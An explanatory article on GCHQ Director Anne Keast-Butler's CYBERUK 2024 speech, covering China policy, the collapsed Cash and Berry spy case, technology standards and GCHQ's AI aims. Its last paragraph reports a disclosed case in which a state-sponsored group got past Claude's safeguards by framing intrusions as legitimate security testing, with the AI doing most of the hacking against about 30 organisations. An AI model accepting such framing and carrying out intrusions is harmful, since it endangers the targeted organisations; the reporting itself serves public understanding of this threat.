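# Anne Keast-Butler's CYBERUK 2024 speech on China, technology and AI

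## What was the speech, and what was happening when she gave it?

Anne Keast-Butler, Director of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence agency, gave the keynote speech at CYBERUK in Birmingham on 14 May 2024. CYBERUK is the government's annual cyber security conference. Reuters described the speech as her first major public one since her appointment the year before (Holden and Pearson, 2024, *China poses genuine and increasing cyber risk, UK spy agency head says*). Her main message was that "Russia and Iran pose immediate threats, but China is the epoch-defining challenge" (Keast-Butler, 2024, *CYBERUK 2024*). She added that GCHQ now devotes more resources to China than to any other single mission. She also described the agency's work on artificial intelligence and asked company boards to take cyber security more seriously.

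### The agency, the conference and the speaker

The government's guide *National intelligence machinery* lists GCHQ as one of three British intelligence and security agencies, alongside the Security Service (MI5), which works mainly inside the UK, and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which works abroad. GCHQ (2009) described its work as two missions. Signals intelligence means intercepting and analysing communications for national security, military operations and law enforcement. Information assurance means protecting the government's data and systems from hackers. Few countries put both in one organisation. This matters for reading the speech because Keast-Butler leads both the people who spy on foreign states' networks and the people who tell British firms how to defend theirs.

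The defensive advice comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ about ten years old. It helps businesses, the public sector and individuals protect the online services and devices they use, according to TransiT's *National Cyber Security Centre*. The NCSC also hosts CYBERUK, which ran from 13 to 15 May in 2024 under the theme "Future Tech, Future Threat, Future Ready". The previous year's conference, in Belfast, drew 2,300 delegates from more than 38 countries, according to NCSC's *Get future ready, set, go*. The audience, then, was mostly cyber security professionals, officials, academics and suppliers, and much of the speech makes better sense as an appeal to them than as a statement of foreign policy.

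Keast-Butler studied mathematics at Oxford and has spent her career in national security. When GCHQ (2023) announced her appointment on 11 April 2023, she was Deputy Director General of MI5, in charge of its operational, investigative and protective security work, including its preparation for and response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Before that, MI5 had lent her to GCHQ for two years, where she ran the agency's work against terrorism and serious organised crime. On another secondment, in Whitehall, she helped to launch the National Cyber Security Programme. She succeeded Sir Jeremy Fleming in May 2023, becoming the 17th Director of GCHQ and the first woman in the post. She still held it on 2 December 2026, when *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow* (Martin, 2026) quoted her on a senior appointment.

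Heads of GCHQ seldom speak in public because most of what they know is secret. The agency's description of itself, which appears on a school website as Coast and Vale's *GCHQ*, says it must work in secret because its adversaries do. GCHQ dates its history from 1919, but no Director gave a major public address until 12 October 2010, when Iain Lobban spoke at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. In that speech, Lobban (2010), in *British Intell Chief*, warned of a "real and credible" cyber threat to critical national infrastructure. Fleming gave his first public speech as Director at CYBERUK in April 2018, about a year into the job. In GCHQ's *Speech at CyberUK18* (2018), he disclosed a major offensive cyber campaign against the Islamic State group, but warned that much of that work was "too sensitive to talk about". By 2024, a new Director's debut at CYBERUK had a precedent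 but was still unusual. Keast-Butler (2026), in *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace*, told a later audience that it is "rare for any head of an intelligence agency to speak in public".

### The weeks before: March to May 2024

Her audience had heard a good deal about China that spring. On 25 March the government published *UK holds China state-affiliated organisations and individuals responsible for malicious cyber activity*, which covered two campaigns. In the first, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that a Chinese state-affiliated entity had compromised the systems of the Electoral Commission, the body that oversees British elections, between 2021 and 2022. In the second, a hacking group known as APT31, which the government ties to China's Ministry of State Security, carried out reconnaissance against British parliamentarians in 2021 but did not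 break into any parliamentary accounts. The government called the finding about APT31 "almost certain" in the main text but only "highly likely" in the background notes. The Foreign Office imposed sanctions on a front company and two members of the group.

The announcement was easy to misread because the government had not accused the sanctioned people and company of the Electoral Commission breach. Jamie MacColl, a cyber security researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, said in the institute's *Western governments struggle to coordinate response to Chinese hacking* (2024) that ministers had "conflated two separate issues". The Chinese embassy called the accusations unfounded and slanderous. Keast-Butler cited the Electoral Commission case in her speech as an example of Chinese activity that Britain had "called out".

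She did not mention a second, more recent incident that had been widely reported the week before. On 7 May the Defence Secretary told the House of Commons that a "malign actor" had gained access to part of the armed forces payment network (Shapps, 2024, *Defence Secretary Oral Statement to provide a Defence Personnel Update*). A contractor ran the system, which held the names and bank details of regular and reserve personnel and some recent veterans, and in a smaller number of cases their addresses. Initial investigations had found no evidence that the intruder had removed any data. Shapps did not say who was responsible, but said the government could not rule out state involvement.

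BBC News' *MoD data breach* went further, reporting that ministers were understood to suspect China, a suggestion that China's embassy rejected. The BBC's sources also said that the investigation was at an early stage and that evidence for a public accusation can take months or years to gather. Keast-Butler's speech was consistent with the lack of a formal accusation. She named the breach that the government had formally attributed to China but not the MoD breach, although she said that "recent events" had shown continuing Chinese interest in Britain, a phrase vague enough for listeners to think of both.

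Also on 7 May, the National Crime Agency and its partners in the US and Australia exposed Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national, as the administrator and developer of the LockBit ransomware group. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment. LockBit supplied tools and infrastructure to a network of "affiliates", who used them to attack victims. Data from the group's systems, which investigators had taken over in February, showed that affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. Their targets included more than 100 hospitals and healthcare companies. The agency said monthly LockBit attacks in the UK had fallen by 73 per cent since February, though the group was still running at limited capacity and trying to rebuild. Keast-Butler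 opened her account of the threats with this case. When she said there is "no hiding place for cyber criminals", she repeated the words that the agency's head, Graeme Biggar, had used a week earlier.

On 13 May, the day before the speech, three men appeared at Westminster Magistrates' Court charged with assisting a foreign intelligence service and with foreign interference. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Three people charged with offences under the National Security Act* identified the service as Hong Kong's. These allegations were untested when Keast-Butler spoke. One of the men, Matthew Trickett, was found dead on 19 May 2024. The others were Chi Leung (Peter) Wai, who had been a Border Force officer, and Chung Biu Yuen, an office manager at the Hong Kong Economic and Trade Office. Two years later a jury convicted both of assisting a foreign intelligence service but could not agree on foreign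 interference. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Two men jailed for Hong Kong spying offences* records that on 18 June 2026 Wai was sentenced to ten years, including four for misconduct in public office, and Yuen to eight.

Also on 13 May, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech on security at Policy Exchange, a London think tank. Sunak (2024) said in *PM speech on security* that the next few years would be "some of the most dangerous yet the most transformational" the country had known. He spoke of "an axis of authoritarian states like Russia, Iran, North Korea, and China" before turning to migration, pensions, education, taxes and cancer treatment. He was speaking as a party leader in an election year as well as Prime Minister. Officials cut political content from the government transcript in nine places, and according to the report carried by Newsday (2024), he accused the Labour opposition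 of "scaremongering about pensions".

Keast-Butler quoted the line about danger and transformation in her opening minute. Holden and Pearson rightly wrote that she echoed Sunak's warnings, but she did not repeat the word "axis". She discussed the four countries largely one at a time and described particular links between them, such as Iran's supply of drones to Russia. She also did not mention anything in his speech that divided the parties.

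### The speech in its own order

Keast-Butler began with ransomware, which she called "the most acute and pervasive cyber threat for UK businesses and organisations". She then turned to Russia, where her new concern was the growing ties between its intelligence services and proxy groups, which are criminal or activist groups that act for a state without formally belonging to it. Next, in two short paragraphs, she described Iran as an aggressive cyber power that people should not underestimate. China came fourth and took up more of the speech than any other country.

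She moved on to technology, covering quantum engineering, the next generation of telecoms, and the almost 10,000 satellites then in orbit. Her strongest example of rapid change was generative AI, and she listed ways that GCHQ was using AI and criminals were abusing it. She briefly noted that 64 countries were holding elections that year and that GCHQ was contributing to the government's Defending Democracy Taskforce. She then discussed the workforce and closed by calling for "resilience, partnerships, and speed".

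The order matters because reports of the speech mostly led with China. Keast-Butler spoke about criminals first and described ransomware as the greatest present danger to British organisations. She called China GCHQ's "top priority". The two claims are compatible because a firm deciding what to protect this year can sensibly rank threats differently from an intelligence agency deciding where to assign its analysts for the next ten years, and she was addressing both.

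The wording of almost all of this is reliable. The American Rhetoric archive published a partial transcript from the audio (Keast-Butler, 2024), which differs from the NCSC's text only in small ways, such as 64 "nations" where the NCSC has "countries".

The most personal part of the speech was about the workforce. She said GCHQ needed "the right mix of minds" and noted that she was the 17th Director and the first woman in 105 years, adding, "You don't need to be a mathematician to be surprised by those numbers." She asked the whole industry to attract more people from ethnic minority backgrounds and more women in science, technology, engineering and mathematics because, she said, a more varied workforce would be better at solving "the seemingly impossible". The American Rhetoric editors objected in a note that she offered no argument for the link between demographic diversity and security.

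That is a fair comment on a passage of a few sentences. Fleming had made the case at greater length in 2018. He recalled that the agency's first head, Alastair Denniston, had known before the Second World War that engineers alone would not be enough and had looked for people who could devise new ways of producing intelligence. Fleming also argued that GCHQ was losing good candidates who never pictured themselves working there. His second argument is stronger because it assumes only that there are talented people in groups from which the agency has recruited too few. Neither Director offered evidence that more diverse teams are better at breaking codes.

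### Resilience, partnerships and speed

Keast-Butler used "resilience" to mean the ability of essential systems to withstand attack or disruption, whoever causes it. She said the infrastructure behind communications, utilities and supply chains was "fragile and vulnerable to disruption", and pointed to the economic shocks from the war in Ukraine and attacks in the Red Sea. The NCSC could lead the work of strengthening it but could not do it alone. "It must be a CEO and a boardroom priority," she said, especially where private companies own the country's critical infrastructure.

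The demand rests on directors' control over their companies' security. GCHQ can warn a water company or a bank about an attacker, but it does not run their networks. Directors decide how much to spend on security, which suppliers to trust and how much risk to accept, and a technical team cannot overrule them. She did not cite the payroll breach, but it illustrates the problem well. The intruder came in through a contractor, where Shapps reported evidence of potential failings, and the Ministry of Defence's own core network was untouched. There is also reason to think that more attention from boards would help. Fleming told the same conference in 2018 that most cyber threats are not sophisticated and that basic security practices remain the best answer to most of them. Those practices mostly require money and persistence, which boards can supply.

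Keast-Butler proposed no means of making boards comply, such as a legal duty, deadline or penalty, though a keynote by an intelligence chief was perhaps not the place to do so. Two years later, in her May 2026 lecture, she was still asking businesses to "take immediate action now".

The partnerships she described were with allied governments and with companies and universities. She called them "our competitive edge" and said they rested on "liberal values, freedom, and innovation". The next speakers were Harry Coker, the US National Cyber Director, and Heather Adkins, who led Google's office for cyber security resilience, so both kinds of partner were represented. Earlier in the speech she had borrowed a phrase from the Foreign Secretary, Lord Cameron, who had spoken at the NCSC's London headquarters the week before about the need to "out-cooperate and out-innovate" adversaries. Fleming had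 made a similar point as GCHQ's director in 2018, when he said that governments alone "will never have all the answers".

Keast-Butler raised speed as part of her discussion of partnerships, complaining that GCHQ and its partners needed to be quicker at matching security problems with technical solutions, involving industry while a technology is still in development, and turning promising innovations into things people can use widely. She gave no example of a project that had moved too slowly and set no target for improvement.

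## What did she mean by calling China "the epoch-defining challenge"?

Keast-Butler was repeating government policy. Ministers had used the phrase since March 2023, when they decided not to call China a threat. She followed that decision with some care, saying that Russia and Iran "pose immediate threats" but calling China a "challenge" and a "risk", though she also spoke of Chinese activities that "threaten the security of the UK". Sixteen months later, a spying prosecution collapsed over much the same distinction.

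### Where the phrase came from

The phrase comes from the UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, an update of Britain's foreign and security policy. In the foreword, Rishi Sunak wrote that China posed "an epoch-defining challenge to the type of international order we want to see". In its section on China policy, the *Integrated Review Refresh* calls the challenge from "China under the Chinese Communist Party" "epoch-defining and systemic", and says that it affects most of what the government does and people's daily lives.

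Keast-Butler's version is shorter and a little stronger. She changed "an" to "the", which sets China above every other challenge, and left out what China was a challenge to. She added that a few sentences later, saying the People's Republic of China (PRC) "poses a significant risk to international norms and values". Her meaning was therefore close to Sunak's. Both had in mind a long contest over how countries behave and who sets the rules, rather than an imminent attack.

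The label was a political compromise. The first Integrated Review, in 2021, had called China a "systemic competitor", a term that some in Sunak's party found mealy-mouthed, according to The Jerusalem Post. The 2023 wording was tougher but still did not call China a threat, which Cyprus Mail (2023) reported would probably disappoint many Conservatives. Ministers did call Russia "the most acute threat" to British security, so Keast-Butler was following an official ranking when she contrasted the two countries.

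The government said it treated China differently because China accounted for nearly a fifth of the world economy, emitted the most carbon and invested the most in sustainable energy. Ministers wanted its cooperation and did not accept that relations were on "a predetermined course". Their policy had three strands, "protect", "align" and "engage", and all three appear in the speech. Keast-Butler said Britain wanted to engage with China on climate change, safe trade and AI safety. She described joint work with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She also defended publicly naming Chinese hackers.

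Before making any accusation, she said that the people of China and the Chinese community overseas had "contributed greatly to life here in the UK". She then mostly called the state she was criticising "the PRC", though she used "China" when she said it "poses a genuine and increasing cyber risk to the UK".

Her statement that GCHQ devotes more resources to China than to "any other single mission" is the most concrete sign of what "epoch-defining" meant inside the agency. It would make China GCHQ's largest mission, but China could still take up well under half of the agency's effort, and she gave no figures for money or staff. This priority is consistent with the 2023 policy, in which the government promised to double funding for China expertise and capabilities across departments.

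### What she accused the Chinese state of doing

Some of Keast-Butler's charges were very general. She spoke of "coercive and destabilising actions" without giving an example. The government had listed several in 2023, including economic pressure on Lithuania, the militarisation of disputed islands in the South China Sea and sanctions against British parliamentarians. She also said, citing Sunak, that China's leadership was increasingly working with others to "reshape the world". According to an editors' note on American Rhetoric's transcript of her speech, the remark came from his speech in Warsaw on 23 April 2024. Sunak had been talking about Russia, Iran, North Korea and China together, but she applied the remark to China alone.

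She was more specific about cyberspace, saying that the PRC's "irresponsible actions weaken the security of the internet for all". She did not explain how, but Computer Weekly's *China poses genuine and increasing cyber security risk to UK* (2024) described one possible way. Chinese law requires companies to report newly discovered software vulnerabilities to the government, and cyber security officials believed that the government was stockpiling them for future attacks. If a state keeps a flaw secret to exploit it, everyone who uses the software remains exposed, including people the state has no interest in attacking.

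She then said China was taking advantage of "a growing commercial ecosystem of hacking outfits and data brokers". The hacking outfits are private firms that break into systems, or build tools for doing so, and sell the results to governments. Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people.

In February 2024, three months before the speech, an unknown person posted online a large set of internal files from one of these firms, i-Soon, a Shanghai company that worked for Chinese police and state security offices. The files included contracts, sales material and chat messages in which employees complained about their pay. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. Prosecutors said the company charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. It carried out some intrusions on request,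 and others on its own initiative before looking for a buyer. This kind of market gives the state access to hackers it doesn't employ, and makes it harder for outsiders to tell who ordered an attack.

Keast-Butler did not name i-Soon, but later cases support her point. In September 2024 the NCSC and its allies exposed a network of 260,000 compromised devices run by Integrity Technology Group, a company linked to China, according to The Independent's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns* (2025). In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries named three more Chinese firms: Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. Richard Horne, who by then led the NCSC, said the three had conducted a malicious global campaign against critical networks on behalf of the Chinese state. Her remark about data brokers has less support, because she offered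 no example and these later disclosures concerned firms involved in hacking.

*GCHQ and NCSC leaders warn of increasing cyber risk from China* (Sims, 2024) made Keast-Butler sound more certain of China's intentions than she was. It quoted her as saying that China had "world-class" cyber capabilities and "intends to use them". Neither phrase is in the published text of her speech, in which she calls the capabilities "advanced" and makes no such statement about intent.

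### Volt Typhoon and Beijing's reply

Two other speakers at the conference did discuss intent. Felicity Oswald, then chief executive of the NCSC, singled out Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. The group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the US and targeted infrastructure operators on Guam, a US island territory in the Pacific. Water companies hold few secrets that a foreign government would want, so the fear was that the hackers were preparing to cause disruption later.

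Oswald said Volt Typhoon showed China's intent "to hold essential networks at risk" and that British providers of essential services should not ignore the warning. Computer Weekly noted that there was no indication the group had targeted organisations in the UK. Her warning relied on American evidence, which is a reasonable basis for companies deciding how to protect themselves but does not show that Chinese hackers had prepared to sabotage British infrastructure.

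Harry Coker, the US National Cyber Director, went further, saying that in a crisis China could use access it had already gained to "wreak havoc in civilian infrastructure and deter US military action". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China Presents Defining Challenge to Global Cybersecurity, Says GCHQ* (2024), he said the Chinese army had built up its cyber programme for "one reason", to hold civilian critical infrastructure at risk. That is probably too simple, since Western governments had for years accused Chinese hackers of stealing commercial secrets, and the Electoral Commission breach also looked like espionage. Keast-Butler's claim that China posed an increasing risk was much easier to defend.

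Beijing rejected the accusations. Wang Wenbin, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on the day of the speech that Britain had repeatedly hyped up allegations about Chinese spies and cyber attacks. The ministry had also said that Volt Typhoon was unrelated to the Chinese government, according to FBC News' *Britain and US sound alarm over growing Chinese cyber threat* (2024). Britain said the same day that it had summoned the Chinese ambassador. Outsiders cannot fully check either side's claims, because governments that accuse hackers usually publish their conclusions and some technical evidence but keep the intelligence secret. The i-Soon files were so useful partly because they came from a contractor and did not depend on the word of a Western agency.

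### The prosecution of Christopher Cash and Christopher Berry

The difference between a challenge and a threat soon mattered in a criminal case. Police had arrested Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, an academic, in March 2023 on suspicion of spying for China. Both men deny wrongdoing, and the Chinese embassy called the allegations "malicious slander". Prosecutors charged them under the Official Secrets Act 1911 in April 2024, a few weeks before Keast-Butler's speech. The Act required proof that the information they allegedly passed on could be useful to "an enemy", so the prosecution had to show that China was an enemy between 31 December 2021 and 3 February 2023.

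The main government witness was Matthew Collins, the deputy national security adviser. In his first statement, from December 2023, he said that China's intelligence services conducted "large scale espionage operations against the UK". He had removed the word "enemy" from a draft because calling China an enemy was not government policy. The statement also quoted the government's description of China as an "epoch-defining challenge", so the phrase was already part of the evidence in the case when Keast-Butler used it in Birmingham.

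Prosecutors thought at first that this statement was enough. But a few weeks after her speech, a judge ruled in a separate case about spying for Russia that a state could count as an enemy if it "presently poses an active threat to the UK's national security". This test was broader than the defence in that case wanted, but it also set what prosecutors had to prove about China. From June 2024 they asked Collins to say that China had been an active threat during the period in question.

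Collins would not say it in those words, according to a letter from Stephen Parkinson, the Director of Public Prosecutions, to four committee chairs (Parkinson, 2025). At a meeting in August 2025, Collins also declined to accept that China had been "opposed or hostile" to British interests. The Crown Prosecution Service formally dropped the case on 15 September. Parkinson insisted that the question had been one of fact, so what ministers had been prepared to say about China in public did not matter.

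Collins saw his role differently. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025), he said he had made clear from the start that his evidence would follow the policy of the government in office at the time of the alleged offences. He would have told a jury about Chinese threats to Britain's secrets, computer systems, economy and democratic institutions, but would not have called China "a threat" in general, because that government had not done so. He admitted that this was "a very fine distinction".

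Ministers defended him. Keir Starmer argued that his Labour government, which had taken office in July 2024, could only describe China in the terms its Conservative predecessor had used, StratNews Global reported. The Attorney General, Lord Hermer, told the committee that the Conservative government had held that China was not an enemy, according to The Spectator Australia's *Hermer takes aim at Kemi over China spy case* (2025).

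The Conservatives blamed Labour. Alex Burghart, opening a Commons debate on 28 October (Parallel Parliament, 2025), asked why the government had been unwilling to say something obviously true. He demanded the minutes of a 1 September meeting at which senior officials had discussed the case. The party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, claimed that Labour had "deliberately collapsed the trial" to please Beijing, as quoted in City AM's *China spying scandal*. Collins and the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Chris Wormald, said the meeting was about handling the diplomatic consequences and that lawyers were there to prevent any discussion of the evidence.

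The committee's report does not support Badenoch's accusation. It found no evidence of a coordinated high-level effort to stop the prosecution, but described a process "beset by confusion and misaligned expectations", according to Dunton (2025), in *Probe into China spy trial collapse finds ‘shambolic’ processes in government*. The confusion was plain at the hearing. Asked whether China had posed "a range of active threats" during the relevant period, Collins answered "Yes". He and the prosecutors seem to have agreed on most of what China had done but disagreed about whether he could sum it up in one word.

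Keast-Butler's speech did not come up in Parkinson's letter or in the committee's session with Collins and Wormald, but other statements by intelligence chiefs were part of the argument. Burghart quoted the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, who had said on 16 October 2025 that Chinese state actors presented a national security threat "every day". The Conservative MP Mark Pritchard, in Parallel Parliament's *China Spying Case Debate* (2025), recalled that a parliamentary inquiry had taken evidence from the director of GCHQ, but that inquiry reported in July 2023, before the CYBERUK speech.

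The speech would have been awkward evidence for either side. The defence could have pointed out that, when comparing the three countries, the head of GCHQ used the word "threats" for Russia and Iran but not for China. The prosecution could have replied that she spoke of Chinese activities that "threaten the security of the UK", and that her example, the Electoral Commission breach, overlapped with the period in the charges. But she spoke more than a year after that period ended, and Collins had already supplied the phrase "epoch-defining challenge".

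In October 2025, after the case had collapsed, Keast-Butler told a conference in London that at CYBERUK she had "absolutely pointed to the cybersecurity threat" from the Chinese Communist Party, according to The Record's *UK facing ‘most contested and complex’ threat in decades, warns GCHQ director* (2025). In the published speech she used the word "risk" and did not mention the party. The substance is much the same, but by October 2025 officials had learned how much could depend on which word they used.

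### Did she soften her line in 2026?

On 27 May 2026 Keast-Butler gave GCHQ's first Annual Lecture at Bletchley Park, the agency's wartime home. She spoke mainly about the speed of technological change and Russian activity against Europe, and mentioned China five times, each time briefly. She called it "a tech superpower with sophisticated cyber, intelligence and military capabilities" and said that it understood the value of data and, like Russia, was investing heavily in space. She also described its technology as "pervasive" and said Britain was helping other countries to withstand its "widespread cyber operations". Fortune (2026) quoted the first phrase slightly differently, as "science and tech superpower".

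The next day the Washington Examiner's *British GCHQ spy chief appeases China’s aggression* (2026) accused her of giving China "a pass" under pressure from Starmer's government, which it said hoped for Chinese investment. The newspaper noted that she mentioned Russian aggression three times but never mentioned Chinese aggression. It did not blame her personally, because civil servants have to follow the government of the day.

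This reading has some support. In 2024 she called the PRC's conduct coercive, destabilising and irresponsible. In 2026 she described what China could do but said very little about what was wrong with its conduct. She no longer used the phrase "epoch-defining challenge" or said that China was GCHQ's top priority. The milder lecture is consistent with what Collins had told the parliamentary committee, which was that the change of government made no great difference to China policy but "definitely" made a difference to the language.

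But the newspaper's count of the word "aggression" is weak evidence, because she had not used it of China in 2024 either. She already spoke much more harshly about Russia than about China then, when the Conservatives were in office. The 2026 lecture also left out her friendlier remarks about China, including the offer to work together on climate change, trade and AI safety. The supposed "olive branch" was a remark that technology did not have to be "made in the UK", provided Britain managed its supply chains and dependencies carefully. The *Examiner* offered no direct evidence that ministers had asked her to change anything, and the lecture's different subject could explain much of the contrast.

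The NCSC was blunter in 2026. Horne told that year's CYBERUK conference in Glasgow that China's intelligence and military agencies showed an "eye-watering level of sophistication", and called the country "a peer competitor in cyber space", Holyrood reported. These remarks still describe China's ability, so they do not fully answer the complaint that officials had stopped condemning its behaviour. His lecture at the Royal United Services Institute comes closer. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), Horne warned that "hostile states, such as Russia, China and Iran" were increasingly targeting the systems behind Britain's essential services. If the institute's summary reflects his wording, the head of the NCSC was now calling China "hostile", a word Collins had refused to use a year earlier.

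## What did she say about AI and competition over technology?

In the part of her speech about China, Keast-Butler said the PRC wanted the world's technology standards to suit its own interests and aimed to "assert its dominance within the next 10 to 15 years". She discussed AI later, without mentioning China. She therefore did not predict that China would dominate AI, although a reader who combines the two passages could easily think she did.

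### Standards and the next "10 to 15 years"

Technology standards are technical rules that let equipment from different makers work together. A phone bought in Leeds works on a network in Lagos because the makers of both followed the same standards. Engineers, companies and governments negotiate these rules in international bodies. A company whose design becomes the standard can profit because it can have products ready before its rivals and often owns patents that they must pay to use. Customers who have built a network around that design then find it expensive to change.

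The less obvious advantage is security, because a standard can determine how a network identifies its users, what information travels with each message and who can cut a connection. In *Director’s 2021 Vincent Briscoe Lecture*, Keast-Butler's predecessor, Fleming (2021), warned that some states build "illiberal values" into standards that other countries may come to rely on.

The best-known example is New IP, a proposal led by the Chinese company Huawei to redesign the Internet Protocol, the rules computers use to address and forward data. Its supporters took it to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, and said it would prepare the internet for the future. Fleming (2022), in *If China is the Question, What is the Answer?*, said New IP would make systems less able to work together. He also said it would move the internet away from the "multistakeholder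 model", in which engineers, companies and civil groups help set the rules, and towards government control and tracking.

New IP could have brought China both kinds of advantage. Huawei sells network equipment and would have gained from a worldwide change to a design it knew better than anyone. A government that wanted to trace people online would have found this easier on a network designed for it. Fleming said the hand of the Chinese state was "very clear", because big Chinese technology companies rarely act in this field without direction from the Party. He inferred this from how such companies usually behave and cited no order or document. He also said the proposal had "not taken root" at the ITU, so it is better evidence of China's ambition than of its success.

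China also competes outside formal standard-setting. It has persuaded many developing countries to adopt its infrastructure through price and functionality, according to RUSI's *The UK and the Chinese Technological Challenge*. If enough countries install the same equipment, it can become the standard in practice, whatever the ITU decides. Fleming gave the example of BeiDou, China's alternative to GPS, which he said the Party had pushed companies to build into exports to more than 120 countries.

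Keast-Butler did not say where "10 to 15 years" came from. It could have been an intelligence assessment, a reading of Chinese plans or a round estimate. She may have had in mind the national standards plan that China's leaders published in 2021, which set goals for 2035, since 10 to 15 years from 2024 is 2034 to 2039. It is also unclear whether "its dominance" refers to standards, which the sentence begins with, or to technology in general, so it will be hard to judge in 2039 whether she was right.

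Fleming had made much the same argument twice, at greater length and without relying on a date. In 2021 he described "concerted campaigns" to dominate the bodies that develop standards. He compared Russian activity to a flaw in one app on a phone, which the owner can probably replace, and said China had the potential to control "the global operating system". In 2022 he said Chinese domination of technology was "not inevitable" and asked Western countries to offer poorer ones an affordable alternative.

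Fleming also called Britain "a rule-making nation", and every technological power tries to write rules that suit it. He objected to what Beijing wanted the rules to do.

Keast-Butler reduced all this to one sentence and added a deadline. She then said "Which is why" and described work with allies, industry and universities to combat cyber threats. This does not really follow, because combating cyber threats does not help win arguments over standards in technical committees. Fleming's remedies addressed the problem more directly. Keast-Butler did not return to standards in her 2026 lecture, where she spoke more loosely of a "narrowing window" for Britain and its allies to stay ahead.

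### Quantum computing, telecoms and satellites

In a single sentence of the 2024 speech, Keast-Butler said that quantum engineering was "reshaping the future of computing", that new telecoms would make the world "a global cloud of interconnectivity", and that the number of satellites placed new demands on the intelligence agencies. She called all this "unimaginable a decade ago", which was an exaggeration, because the British government had announced a national programme for quantum technologies in 2013.

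Keast-Butler did not mention in the 2024 speech that a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now protecting payments and state secrets, which is the main reason for an intelligence agency to worry about the technology. She raised this in 2026, when she urged businesses to meet the NCSC's timetable for protecting their systems. She said practical quantum technology had "always been a decade away", but that this had changed. She also cited reports that satellite images had supported Iranian attacks in the Gulf, a concrete example of why satellites matter.

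In 2024, her answer to this competition was to "out-cooperate and out-innovate", a phrase she borrowed from the Foreign Secretary, David Cameron. She dropped the first verb from his title, *Out-compete, out-cooperate, out-innovate*. Cameron had explained "out-compete" in terms of defence spending, saying that every NATO member should reach 2 per cent of GDP and that 2.5 per cent should then become the benchmark. This had little relevance to an audience of cyber security specialists. Higher defence spending was also a new government promise in an election year, which gave her, as a civil servant, another reason to leave it out.

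### GCHQ's three aims for AI

Keast-Butler said that generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code in response to instructions, was advancing "at an exponential rate", faster than even the people leading its development had expected. She gave no measurements and named no company or model.

She said GCHQ's first aim was to help ensure that security and safety were "hardwired into AI development". The NCSC had already published guidelines for building AI systems securely, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed in November 2023. GCHQ's second aim was to understand how adversaries were using AI, or planned to use it, to cause harm.

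The third was "exploring" how AI could improve GCHQ's own work. That was an understatement, because she then said the agency was already using AI "across all parts of the intelligence and security cycle" to support its staff. She gave no examples until 2026, when she mentioned improving algorithms, translating foreign languages and finding "needles in haystacks". On both occasions she said GCHQ used AI responsibly and ethically, but she didn't explain what checks it applied.

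She then listed ways people were misusing AI. Child sexual offenders were using it to create "increasingly severe material", and fraudsters were using it to draft convincing phishing emails. "Others", whom she did not name, were using it to enhance ransomware, break into systems, spread disinformation and erode trust in democratic institutions. She said GCHQ had responded by using its intelligence to prevent "many millions of pounds" of fraud and by carrying out cyber operations to remove child sexual abuse material. She presented this as a defence against the misuse of AI, but did not say how much of the fraud or the material involved AI.

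### What she left out

Keast-Butler mentioned China in connection with AI only once in the speech, as a possible partner. After offering to work with Beijing on AI safety, she said "it matters" that China had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park. The Bletchley Declaration is a statement on AI risks that 28 countries and the EU agreed to at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It imposes no specific duties, but its signatories, including both China and the United States, accepted that the most capable AI systems could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

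She did not discuss Chinese AI companies or the advanced chips that developers need to train large models. Chips were already a well-known issue, since the United States had restricted their sale to China in October 2022. That same month, Fleming had warned that Britain could not recreate the scale of Taiwan's chip industry and that events in the Taiwan Strait could therefore damage the country's resilience. A short keynote cannot cover everything, and trade in chips is mostly a matter for other departments. Still, she said very little about whether China was catching up in AI, so the speech is not useful evidence on that question.

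She did not discuss the possibility of people losing control of an AI system either. Every harm she listed came from someone using AI for a bad purpose, although the Bletchley Declaration had also mentioned unintended problems of control. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, addressed the subject at the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026. According to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), she spoke of "imminent recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build more capable AI. She wanted mechanisms to ensure that AI did not "surge beyond our ability to oversee or control" it.

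### Hackers and AI since the speech

The warning about hackers was better supported than the forecast about standards. In January 2024, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* had judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. British intelligence analysts reserve that phrase for judgements they consider about 95 per cent likely or more. NCSC's 2025 paper *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* used it again, judging that AI would continue to make parts of hacking operations more effective and efficient.

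ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reported that, according to the second assessment, attackers were by then using AI to look for software flaws, study their victims, develop malware and deceive people. Both assessments come from a part of Keast-Butler's own agency, so they show that her remarks were in line with its analysts' views but don't independently confirm them.

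Technology companies have supplied some of that. Three months before the speech, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hacking groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models, mostly for research, translation and help with code. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed a much more serious case. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had got round its safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes produced login details that did not work. The hackers used an American product, so a state does not need a strong AI industry of its own to attack this way.

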